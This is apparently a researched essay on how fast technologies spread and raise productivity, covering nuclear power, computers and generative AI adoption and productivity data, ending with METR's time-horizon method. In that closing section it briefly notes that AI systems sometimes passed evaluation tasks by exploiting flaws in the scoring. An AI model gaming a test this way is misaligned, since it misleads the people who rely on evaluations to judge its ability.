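Work on the first reactor intended only for peaceful research began at Brookhaven, near New York, in August 1947. A small Soviet station at Obninsk started supplying a public grid in 1954. In 1973, nuclear power still provided about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Its share peaked at about 17.5 percent in 1996 and has since fallen to around 9 percent.

Civil nuclear power spread about as slowly as steam and electric motors had, even though it used the same physics as the bomb. Reactors had to compete with coal, and a utility with a working coal station had the same reason to wait as the mill owner with a working steam engine. Reactors also took years to build and needed a grid large enough to use their output.

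### How unusual was the jump?

The research group AI Impacts has tried to measure how often technologies leap ahead of their past trends. It collected data on 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. For each advance, it calculated how many years the gain would have taken on the old trend, then subtracted the years that had actually passed. The group's *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an invented example in which a quantity stands at 600 units and has been growing by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years on the old trend, so the machine is 95 years early.

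*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports ten events that caused large, robust jumps in progress, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first non-stop transatlantic flight in 1919, and the atomic bomb. The researchers called a jump large if it equalled at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure obvious. Such jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends studied, but the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them, so the proportion would probably be much lower in a fair sample of technologies.

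In the thousand years or so before 1945, the power of the best explosives, weight for weight, doubled roughly twice, from about half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The Nagasaki bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure, a jump of another eleven doublings. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around 7,000 years of progress at the old rate, or over 3,000 years on other assumptions about the trend.

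Explosive power per dollar may not have jumped at all. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 prices, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500, while the same power from one additional atomic bomb cost $16,800, excluding development costs. The second figure is shaky because it relies on a price that the pilot of the Nagasaki mission quoted to an admiral. Still, the bomb's advantage was clearly that a single aircraft could do far more damage. After the war, American analysts estimated that 220 bombers with conventional weapons would have been needed to match the damage one aircraft did at Hiroshima.

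Grace's explanation, in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), is that nuclear reactions release about 100,000 times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers couldn't start with a weak bomb and improve it gradually. A reader objected that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the power of only 10 tons of TNT. But soldiers could carry that weapon, so it was still hundreds of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

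Neither of the AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, contained a jump of even ten years' progress. The data end in 2018, so they can't rule out a jump in later systems. Smooth progress can also have sudden effects. Aircraft improved for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly far enough. When one managed it in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner. If a harmful task requires every step to be completed, a steadily improving AI system could likewise become dangerous suddenly, when it first completes the one step it had always failed.

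### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some researchers compare AI with the start of a nuclear chain reaction. A pile of uranium does little as workers add to it, until each splitting atom causes more than one other to split, on average. The reaction then grows by itself. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has drawn this analogy, and that it is unrelated to the jump in explosive power. The analogy illustrates what a feedback loop in AI research might look like, but only evidence about AI can show whether such a loop exists.

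The case for applying lessons from nuclear control to AI is that both technologies depend on scarce materials. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model requires large numbers of specialised chips. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts this similarity and notes that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI, but argues that the important similarities end there. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors can distinguish civil from military work. They can't do the same for AI, because a model that finds flaws in software can help to repair it or to attack it.

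Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz add in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, that people can copy software indefinitely and that companies profit from making models widely available. A government that wanted a second bomb had to produce more uranium or plutonium, whereas someone who obtains a trained model can copy it in minutes and needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it. Restricting chips is therefore a more promising way to delay new models than to contain existing ones.

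Even the first of these tasks is harder than counting uranium. Nuclear inspectors use fixed thresholds, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The Peace Research Center Prague (2024) points out that an equivalent threshold for computing power would have to keep changing, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips.

Governments also owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and sell it for thousands of purposes. In 1946 the consultants could propose handing all dangerous plants to an international authority because hardly any businesses depended on them yet. A similar plan for AI would disrupt companies and public services that already use it every day.

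## Computers and the internet: shorter lags and one brief boom

Electronic computers and nuclear weapons were both developed during the Second World War. ENIAC, a computer funded by the US Army, ran a calculation for the hydrogen bomb as one of its first jobs in late 1945. Businesses began buying computers in the early 1950s, and the machines spread through the economy much as electric motors had. The productivity boom that economists expected did not come until the mid-1990s, and it lasted only about ten years.

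### Solow's paradox

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a *New York Times* review of a book on American manufacturing, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, American output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973, but by only 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997.

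*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several explanations, including the common one that computers weren't really everywhere. They made up a small share of the capital stock, as steam engines had in 1830. Another explanation was that the statistics missed the gains. Firms used many of the computers in services such as banking, whose output is hard to measure. A cash machine that lets customers withdraw money at midnight, for example, adds little to a bank's measured output. But service output was just as hard to measure before 1973, so mismeasurement explains the slowdown only if the errors grew.

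### The surge and its end

Productivity growth picked up around 1995. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) reports that US output per hour grew roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, the only such burst since the 1970s.

Growth in output per hour rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s. In 2000 Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, used growth accounting to attribute about two-thirds of that rise to making and using computers. The increase from computers alone was larger than steam's whole contribution in its best twenty years, which Crafts estimated at 0.38 points.

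The two-thirds includes the productivity gains of computer manufacturers, whose chips were improving at the pace of Moore's law. These firms could raise their productivity without waiting for customers to reorganise, so the surge overstates how quickly the rest of the economy learned to use computers.

The boom ended around 2004. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, put growth in total factor productivity at 1.63 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 0.40 percent from 2005 to 2017. If the earlier rate had continued, American output at the end of 2017 would have been about 17 percent higher. Syverson (2022), in lecture slides also titled *The Productivity J-Curve*, counts slowdowns in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

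Economists still disagree about what caused the slowdown. The financial crisis of 2008 made it worse but came too late to have started it. Robert Gordon argues that inventors had already found the most valuable and easiest improvements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered whether the statistics had missed a large amount of investment.

### The productivity J-curve

When a firm redesigns its procedures and trains its staff around new computers, it creates something of lasting value that national accounts mostly leave out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that measured productivity is therefore too low while firms do this work and too high once they benefit from it.

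As a made-up example, suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. Ten of the workers spend two years building an online ordering system instead of making goods. They then return to their old jobs, and the system adds $400,000 a year to sales.

| | Before | While building | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.4 million |
| Yearly value of work on the system | – | $1.0 million | – |
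| Sales per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $104,000 |

Sales per worker fall by 10 percent and then jump by almost 16 percent. But the workers are no less productive while they build the system, since they are making $1 million of software that nobody counts. The extra $400,000 afterwards is the return on a system that cost $2 million. Because the system isn't counted among the firm's assets, this return appears in the statistics as a gain in efficiency. On a graph, the error in measured productivity first dips and then rises, roughly like a letter J.

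For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula for how far official figures understate yearly growth in total factor productivity. For each type of investment, the understatement is

(m − 1) × s × (growth of investment − growth of the capital stock),

where s is the measured investment as a share of output, and m is the value that firms create, counted and uncounted, for each dollar of measured investment. Suppose that software investment is 2 percent of output and that each dollar comes with nine dollars of uncounted work, so m is 10. If software investment grows by 8 percent a year and the capital stock by 3 percent, official figures understate growth by 9 × 0.02 × 5, or 0.9 percentage points. If software investment later slows to 1 percent a year, they overstate it by about 0.4 points. When investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, the error disappears.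 Spending on research and development had been growing steadily for decades, so it hardly distorted the figures.

The value of m is the weakest part of the calculation. Economists estimate it by comparing firms' stock-market value with the assets on their books. An earlier study found about $12 of market value for each dollar of computers, with a standard error of $4, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed $10. But investors may also pay more for a firm because it has little competition, or because of a bubble, as in 1999. In either case, the estimate would include hidden investment that firms never made.

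The J-curve doesn't explain either puzzling period, even with a high value of m. For both hardware and software, the measurement errors became noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark. They made growth during the boom look too low, so the boom was bigger than official figures show. In the 2018 paper, correcting for them made the slowdown after 2004 slightly worse.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues later reduced their estimates. They now put the true level of productivity 11.3 percent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap grew by only about 0.3 percentage points a year, so hidden investment could explain at most a quarter of the 1.23-point slowdown.

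The J-curve is still a good reason not to dismiss a technology because its early productivity figures are weak. But the figures would look just as weak if the technology were a disappointment. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence that firms are making the hidden investments and that these pay off.

### Electricity and information technology compared

*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares how the American economy reacted to electricity and to information technology. It dates the electrification era from 1894 to 1930 and starts the information technology era in 1971, the year Intel introduced its first microprocessor. An earlier version (Rousseau and Jovanovic, 2004) judged both by the three marks of a general-purpose technology and found that electricity spread more widely through the economy, while information technology improved faster and prompted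 more new inventions.

Productivity nevertheless slowed more in the computer era than it had during electrification. Productivity growth was already fading in 2005, when Jovanovic and Rousseau saw reasons for optimism because computers were still spreading and their prices were falling steeply. Rapid improvement and falling prices, which are also the most striking facts about AI, were not enough to sustain the boom.

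Whether the productivity lag was shorter for computers than for electricity depends on the starting date. The surge came about fifty years after the first electronic computers, longer than the forty usually given for electric power, but about 25 years after Intel's microprocessor. Esposito and Zhang count from the first mass-market personal computers in 1977, which gives a lag of 18 years. The later dates are reasonable if most firms had little use for a computer until it was small and cheap, but by the same logic, the lag for steam could be counted from high-pressure engines.

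New firms may have helped shorten the lag, because they can organise themselves around computers from the start without waiting for old equipment to wear out. Esposito and Zhang find that by 1998, firms that had first hired workers in 1978 or later supplied 42 percent of American payroll jobs. But new firms appear in every era, so this figure doesn't show that computers spread differently from motors.

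### How long technologies take to arrive

The evidence that diffusion has become faster is much better. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries, including steamships, railways, cars, telephones, electricity, personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

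This adoption lag is the time until a technology arrives in a country, which can happen long before most people there use it. Records of the first use are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from the shape of the growth curve. Use of a technology typically grows very fast at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably adopted the technology later than one where growth has levelled off. The first American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788. In a working-paper version, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimate that steamships and motor ships arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

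They also found that the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival was, on average, 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later. The trend was almost equally steep before and after 1950, so it began long before computers or modern globalisation.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the work to 25 technologies in 139 countries, with an average lag of 42 years. The lags for some of them show the trend:

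| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanised cotton spindles | 1779 | 130 years |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 73 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

The estimated lags for recent technologies are probably too short. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, so the longest lag they could record for a technology invented in 1983 was twenty years, and the average leaves out countries that had not yet adopted it. The researchers also discarded about a third of their estimates, mostly because these implied that a country had adopted a technology well before it was invented. The lags also depend on the invention date chosen, and the personal computer's would be almost thirty years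 longer if measured from the electronic computers of the 1940s. These problems make the exact slope uncertain, but they can't explain why lags were already shrinking among nineteenth-century technologies, which had plenty of time to spread before 2003.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) added newer technologies to the data. Fourth-generation mobile networks had an average lag of only two years. But the lag was 37 years for electric cars, counted from a General Motors prototype of 1973, and 56 years for solar power, counted from the silicon cell of 1954. Like the early steam engine, both were too expensive for most buyers for decades. A recent invention can still spread slowly if it is expensive or needs a lot of new equipment.

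### Arriving is not the same as being used

Poorer countries now get new technologies almost as soon as rich ones. According to Comin and Hobijn, the telegraph took 30 years longer to reach sub-Saharan African countries than the average country, but the most recent technologies took only one or two years longer. This makes new technologies less safe, because when one arrives everywhere at about the same time, few countries can learn from the mistakes of others the way Britain did with electric power.

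Comin and Mestieri also measured how intensively countries use technologies, such as how many computers they have or how much electricity they use, after allowing for the size of their economies. They compared 17 rich, mostly Western countries with the rest, which used the average technology only 47 percent as intensively. The gap was wider for newer technologies, even though these had reached the other countries sooner after their invention. Average income in the 17 countries rose from 1.9 times that of the rest in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in when countries adopted technologies and how much they used them account for about three-quarters of this increase.

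Fink and colleagues find that this pattern has reversed for mobile networks, with developing countries at 135 percent of the rich-country level for 4G. However, their figures count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they use it. One mast can cover a whole town, but each firm there still has to work out how to use the connection.

### What the trend predicts

Comin and Hobijn warn that their trend "cannot go on forever". If the lag kept falling by 4.3 years per decade from the internet's six years, it would have reached zero for technologies invented in the late 1990s. Comin and Mestieri avoid this problem by fitting a percentage decline:

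ln(lag) = 4.23 − 0.0106 × (year of invention − 1820).

By this formula, the typical lag halves about every 65 years. For a technology invented in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, the predicted lag is about eight years. Dating the invention to the deep-learning breakthroughs of 2012 instead raises the predicted lag to nine years but moves the predicted arrival in the typical country from 2030 to 2021. Fink and colleagues' separate estimate for technologies invented after 1990 implies a lag of under two years, but it is based entirely on mobile network coverage.

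Almost any successful new technology should spread faster than steam or electricity did, especially one that people can use on computers and phones they already own. AI would be unusually fast only if it spread faster than the personal computer and the internet, including in how much people use it at work.

For productivity, there is no comparable trend across many technologies, only a few cases with disputed starting dates. If AI followed the most favourable precedent, the 18 years from the personal computer to the productivity surge of the 1990s, a boom would begin around 2040. That surge added about one percentage point a year to growth for roughly a decade, which provides a benchmark for the size of an AI boom. An AI boom that came in the early 2030s, or lasted much longer than a decade, would be a break with the past.

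## How fast generative AI has spread, and what it has done to productivity

By mid-2026, 45 percent of employed Americans used generative AI for work. Computers reached the same share of workers in about 1993, sixteen years after the first mass-market models went on sale. Generative AI is therefore one of the fastest technologies to enter the workplace, although whether it spread faster than the internet depends on when one starts counting. Economists have so far found much less evidence that it has raised productivity than that it has spread quickly.

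### A survey question from 1984

In October 1984 the US Census Bureau began asking employed people whether they directly used a computer for their job. Forty years later, in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) used the same wording to ask about generative AI, so they can compare the answers with those about computers. They surveyed about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 online every quarter.

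The respondents come from a commercial online survey panel, so they may be keener on new software than the average worker. Bick and colleagues weight the answers to match official figures on education, employment and occupation. The weighted sample also comes close to the official distribution of earnings, which they did not use for weighting. A second survey with a different online panel found nearly the same rate of AI use, and Bick and colleagues' results agree with surveys of ChatGPT use that didn't require internet access. A large bias therefore seems unlikely.

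Their quarterly tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, puts use at 33 percent of workers in the third quarter of 2024 and 31 percent in the fourth. It then rose every quarter, by an average of 2.4 percentage points, to 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Adoption has evidently grown much more slowly than the models have improved. Over those eighteen months, the share of workers using AI grew by less than half, while the time horizons of AI systems grew about sixfold, even at the slower of METR's doubling times.

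Some of these figures have changed since Bick and colleagues first reported them. In a 2024 article for the St. Louis Fed, also titled *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, they wrote that 28 percent of workers used generative AI in August 2024. The figure in the tracker is now 33 percent. Their working paper found that AI had entered workplaces as fast as the personal computer, but the version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* published in *Management Science* in 2026 concludes that AI was faster. Since a figure can change by five points after it is first reported, small differences between technologies don't mean much.

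The polling company Gallup also found rising use at work, but a survey by Hartley and colleagues found a decline, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

### When to start the clock

Esposito and Zhang compare AI with earlier technologies by dividing the history of each into three stages: a breakthrough, a first usable product and a mass standard. For computers, these are the microprocessor of 1971, the first mass-market machines of 1977 and the IBM PC of 1981. For AI, they choose AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012; GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI released in February 2019; and ChatGPT, from November 2022.

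Seven years after its first usable product, generative AI had reached 45 percent of workers. Computers had reached only 25 percent at the same point and took sixteen years to reach 46 percent. The internet reached 42 percent six years after it opened to commercial traffic in 1995.

GPT-2 is an odd choice of first product. OpenAI published it as research, and hardly anyone could have used it for their job, whereas someone who bought an Apple II in 1977 could take it home and use it. The date for the internet has the opposite problem, since universities had been using the network for more than a decade by 1995. Other starting points give quite different results:

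| Clock starts at | Generative AI | Personal computer | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough (2012, 1971, 1983) | 13.5 years | 22 years | 18 years |
| First usable product (2019, 1977, 1995) | 7 years | 16 years | 6 years |
| Mass-market product (2022, 1981, 1995) | 3.5 years | 12 years | 6 years |

*Time until 45 percent of US workers used generative AI (mid-2026), 46 percent used a computer (1993) and 42 percent used the internet (2001). The 1983 date for the internet is the one Comin and Mestieri use.*

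AI was faster than the computer from all three starting points. Computers took 1.6 times as long as AI when counted from the breakthroughs, and 3.4 times as long when counted from the mass-market products. AI was somewhat slower than the internet from Esposito and Zhang's own starting point, but faster from the other two.

Measuring AI's spread from AlexNet and the computer's from the IBM PC would compare a laboratory result with a finished product. It would make AI look slower, at 13.5 years against 12 for the computer. It would also understate AI's spread, because the survey counts only generative AI. The 45 percent excludes the use of other deep learning products, such as automatic translation, which people had used for years before ChatGPT.

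The choice of starting date matters for electricity too. Esposito and Zhang count from 1896, when a transmission line began carrying power from Niagara Falls to Buffalo, and find that electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years later. Reaching that share took 21 years if we count from 1883, when factories first used electric motors.

One way around the problem is to measure how long each technology took to gain the same share of workers. The share who used a computer rose by 12 percentage points in five years, from 25 percent in 1984 to 37 percent in 1989. The share using generative AI rose by 12 points in less than two years, between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Internet use grew faster still, from 26 percent of workers in 2000 to 42 percent in 2001, but it was still at 42 percent in 2003. Generative AI use could stall in the same way once most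 people who work at a screen have tried it.

AI has a bigger lead when use outside work is included. Bick and colleagues (2024) found that about 40 percent of adults used generative AI two years after ChatGPT appeared. The internet took about five years to reach that level, and the personal computer about twelve. By May 2026 the share was 62 percent, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), republished by Equitable Growth. The personal computer had reached 66 percent twenty years after the IBM PC came out.

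### Why the figures for firms are lower

The share of firms that say they use AI is less than half the share of workers who do. The main source on firms is a Census Bureau survey sent every two weeks to a sample of businesses with employees. Esposito and Zhang report that 3.7 percent of these businesses used AI in September 2023 and 24 percent in October 2026, but a good part of the increase came from a change to the survey question.

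Until November 2025, the U.S. Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about use in "any of its business functions" (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*). A bakery that used ChatGPT only to write job advertisements could honestly have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from 10 percent in October 2025 to 17 percent the next month. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) reports that the rate in manufacturing rose by 159 percent between the two versions of the question.

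The increase since then is real growth. The Bureau's results, listed in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, rose from 17.3 percent in mid-November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026. This was roughly what businesses had expected. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 20 and 23 percent of businesses surveyed from December to May expected to be using AI within six months.

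On October 19, 2026, the Bureau changed the wording again because of an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this used to be called AI. The next two surveys found 24.2 and 25.0 percent, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

Allen explains that surveys from late 2025 produced such different numbers because they measured different things. The Census Bureau found that 18 percent of firms used AI, Bick and colleagues found that 41 percent of workers did, and a survey of executives implied that 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that did. Suppose a town has ten firms. One has 100 employees and uses AI, and the other nine have four employees each and don't. Only 10 percent of the firms use AI, but almost three-quarters of the town's workers are employed by a firm that does. American firms are similarly uneven in size, and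 57 percent have fewer than five employees. By October 2026, about 41 percent of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21 percent of those with five to nine.

The survey of workers is the best guide to how far AI has spread through the workforce. The executives' figure measures how many people work somewhere that uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves.

### What it means to be a user

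Workers could adopt AI quickly partly because they already had everything they needed to use it. In the 1980s an employer had to buy an expensive computer before workers could use one on the job, and the internet required a modem and a contract. ChatGPT was free and ran on computers and phones that people already owned. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) also cites existing digital infrastructure as a reason for the fast adoption, and adds that anyone who can type or speak can use the technology without training.

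AI has therefore spread quickly partly because people had already spent decades installing computers and networks. Mill owners who connected one electric motor to their old shafts also adopted the new technology easily, but they gained little from it. An employee who opens a chatbot in a browser to polish an email is in a similar position, because the rest of the job has not changed.

Most users also use AI rather lightly. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their job, but only 12 percent had used it every day in the previous week. In the 2024 surveys, about a third of those who used AI at work spent an hour or more with it on days they used it, and a fifth spent less than fifteen minutes. Bick and colleagues estimate that AI assisted between 1 and 7 percent of all American working hours in late 2024. The range is wide because respondents chose from broad categories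 of time.

Bick and colleagues have since shown survey respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation, asked which ones they perform, and then asked AI users which tasks it regularly helps with. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But fewer than 3 percent of tasks were done with AI's help by at least half of the people who performed them. The highest rate was 61 percent, for reading documents to gather technical information.

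AI's technical ability explains only some of these differences. Researchers predicted from the content of the job that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use AI, but only 17 percent did. Such jobs involve sensitive records, and for tasks such as prescribing treatment, privacy rules and the harm mistakes can cause also keep use low. A more capable model could make fewer mistakes, but the privacy rules would still apply.

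Use inside firms is just as limited. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census Bureau data from the winter of 2025–26, found that 57 percent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only an hour and a half a week.

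Light use may be an early stage. People who have used generative AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and Bick and colleagues think this is mainly because they have learned how to use it. But enthusiasts may also have started earlier, so newer users won't necessarily come to use it as much. If learning does explain most of the difference, the hours people spend with AI will keep growing for years after the number of users has levelled off.

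Generative AI has spread through the American workforce faster than the personal computer did, and at a speed similar to or greater than the internet's. This is notable, but it largely continues a two-century trend of technologies arriving faster. It is unclear whether workers also use AI more intensively than early users used computers. The 1984 survey did not ask about intensity, so Bick and colleagues wrote their own questions and have no answers from the computer's early years to compare with the new ones.

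### Time saved and output gained

Bick and colleagues asked AI users how much longer their previous week's work would have taken without it. The average user in late 2024 reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, or about two hours in a forty-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including those who never used AI, the saving was 1.4 percent of hours. They calculate that this could raise productivity by 1.1 percent.

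This is a one-time gain in the level of productivity, and it depends on workers correctly estimating how much time they save and using that time to produce more. If the whole gain had arrived in the two years after ChatGPT's release, it would have added about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The computer boom added about one point a year for a decade.

Executives have noticed less of an effect. Nine in ten of those surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is again just under half a percentage point a year.

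Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) report in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* that U.S. output per hour has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. It has grown about 2.5 percent a year, compared with 1.2 percent before the pandemic. If AI were responsible for the difference, it would already have added as much to productivity growth as the computer boom did.

AI probably isn't the main cause of the national improvement in productivity. Çakır Melek and Miller found that most of the improvement came from a small group of industries. Productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, but this explained little of the national change. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar relationship in Europe and the United States, but did not establish that AI caused the faster growth. Industries that were already modernising quickly may have been the first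 to try AI.

Timing is another reason to doubt that AI explains the recent improvement in productivity growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that the improvement mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI has had only a small effect so far, though they think large and lasting gains are likely. Çakır Melek and Gallin, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, attribute the improvement partly to the business cycle and partly to more lasting changes in the economy.

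Not everyone accepts this reading. Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, initially wrote that the gains found in studies of individual workers were not yet visible in national statistics. In March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official figures, Imas argued that the gains were beginning to show. AI may well have contributed to the most recent growth, even if it didn't start the acceleration. But the revision shows only that productivity grew faster than statisticians had thought, not what caused the growth.

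The short-term figures can't settle the argument either. Frey points out that output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025, but that a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco rose by only 0.2 percent. The Bank's measure excludes the effect of firms working their staff and machines harder, which can raise output per hour without any new technology. However, the 1.8 percent is one quarter's growth expressed as a yearly rate, while the 0.2 percent covers a full year, so the difference between them exaggerates how much the adjustment matters.

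### Spending on AI

Companies have meanwhile spent enormous sums on data centers, which raises economic output even if nobody becomes more productive. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that this construction had raised US output by only about 0.3 percent, because companies import most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices had also encouraged spending, and the estimated combined effect was to raise output by about 0.6 percent and lower unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

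Furman deliberately left productivity gains out of the calculation. In November 2026 Furman saw some signs of them but called them "debatable and not large". The effects of spending could also disappear. If construction stopped and share prices fell back, the model implies a loss of roughly the same size, and it would come faster than the gain did. By contrast, a firm that has learned to produce more per hour can keep doing so after an investment boom ends.

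Investors expect more from AI than current figures show. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that financial markets respond strongly to news about AI, but data on output and jobs show few signs of a broad transformation.

### Will AI fall short of the computer boom?

Frey, an economist who has written widely on automation, doubts that AI will match even the brief boom of the 1990s. Computers mostly sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could trust the results. Someone might type a wrong number into a spreadsheet, but its arithmetic was correct. Generative AI produces finished-looking work that may contain plausible mistakes, so someone with enough expertise has to check it. Frey calls this extra work the verification tax.

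Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to write a memo, and AI can draft it in a few minutes. If checking the draft takes one hour, the lawyer saves almost four. If the lawyer has to look up every case and reconstruct the argument, checking may take five hours, and the lawyer saves no time. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell faced consequences for checking too little, after opposing lawyers found invented citations in one of its court filings.

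Frey cites two studies that fit the argument. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14 percent, with the largest gains among beginners. The workers' tasks were standardised, so it was easy to tell whether an answer was good. But in a METR trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 percent longer when they could use AI, mostly because of the time they spent writing prompts, waiting and correcting the results.

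The second study tested tools from early 2025, and AI systems have become much better at programming since then. Frey's general point still holds, because a faster model doesn't by itself make a lawyer read faster. But firms already check human work, as when a senior lawyer reviews a junior colleague's draft, so the important question is whether an AI draft needs more checking than a human one. The answer will differ between occupations and change as the models make fewer mistakes. Frey also warns that firms may hire fewer beginners because of AI and later find that they have too few experts to do the checking.

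Supporters of the productivity J-curve would reply that weak figures are normal while firms are still reorganising. Frey wants firms to create records of where an AI system's claims came from, logs of what it did, and clear standards for checking its work, all of which are hidden investments of the kind the J-curve describes. If firms are already making these investments, the verification tax could fall over time.

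There is some evidence for the J-curve. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives, who reported larger productivity gains than their firms could measure. The J-curve would produce this gap, but so would wishful thinking, and Allen notes that senior executives may feel pressure to present AI as a success. The J-curve also failed to explain the original Solow paradox.

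Esposito and Zhang face the same difficulty with jobs. Through early 2026, employment in the industries most exposed to AI had changed no differently than in other industries. Their model predicts this if the efficiency gains from AI spread over about seven years, but the figures would look the same if AI had no effect on employment.

If AI follows the pattern of earlier technologies, a productivity boom is not due yet. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis believes that technologies usually take 20 to 30 years to spread across regions, occupations and firms, and that a lag of three to five years for AI "would be a huge change". ChatGPT was four years old in November 2026. Four years after the IBM PC came out, economists had not yet begun to ask why computers hadn't produced the expected productivity gains.

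At most, the evidence shows that AI has raised American productivity slightly, probably by less than half a percentage point a year. Computers added much more at their peak, but very little when they were as new as generative AI is now. Frey's prediction would start to look wrong if productivity growth spread from a few industries to most of those that use AI heavily, and workers there spent less time checking its output. Neither had clearly happened by late 2026.

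## How fast AI models are improving

While workers were adopting AI, the models improved so quickly that many standard tests stopped being useful, because models already answered nearly every question correctly. The best-known alternative is to rate models by how long people need to do the same work.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. In the current method, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has a clear goal that a computer can check. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so a task that takes one expert one hour and another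 four hours counts as a two-hour task.

Next, an AI system attempts every task six times, using tools that let it run code, for example. Reviewers look for runs in which it passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct the results.

METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the system's successes and failures. The curve gives the probability of success on a task that takes a human expert time t:

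P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t)))

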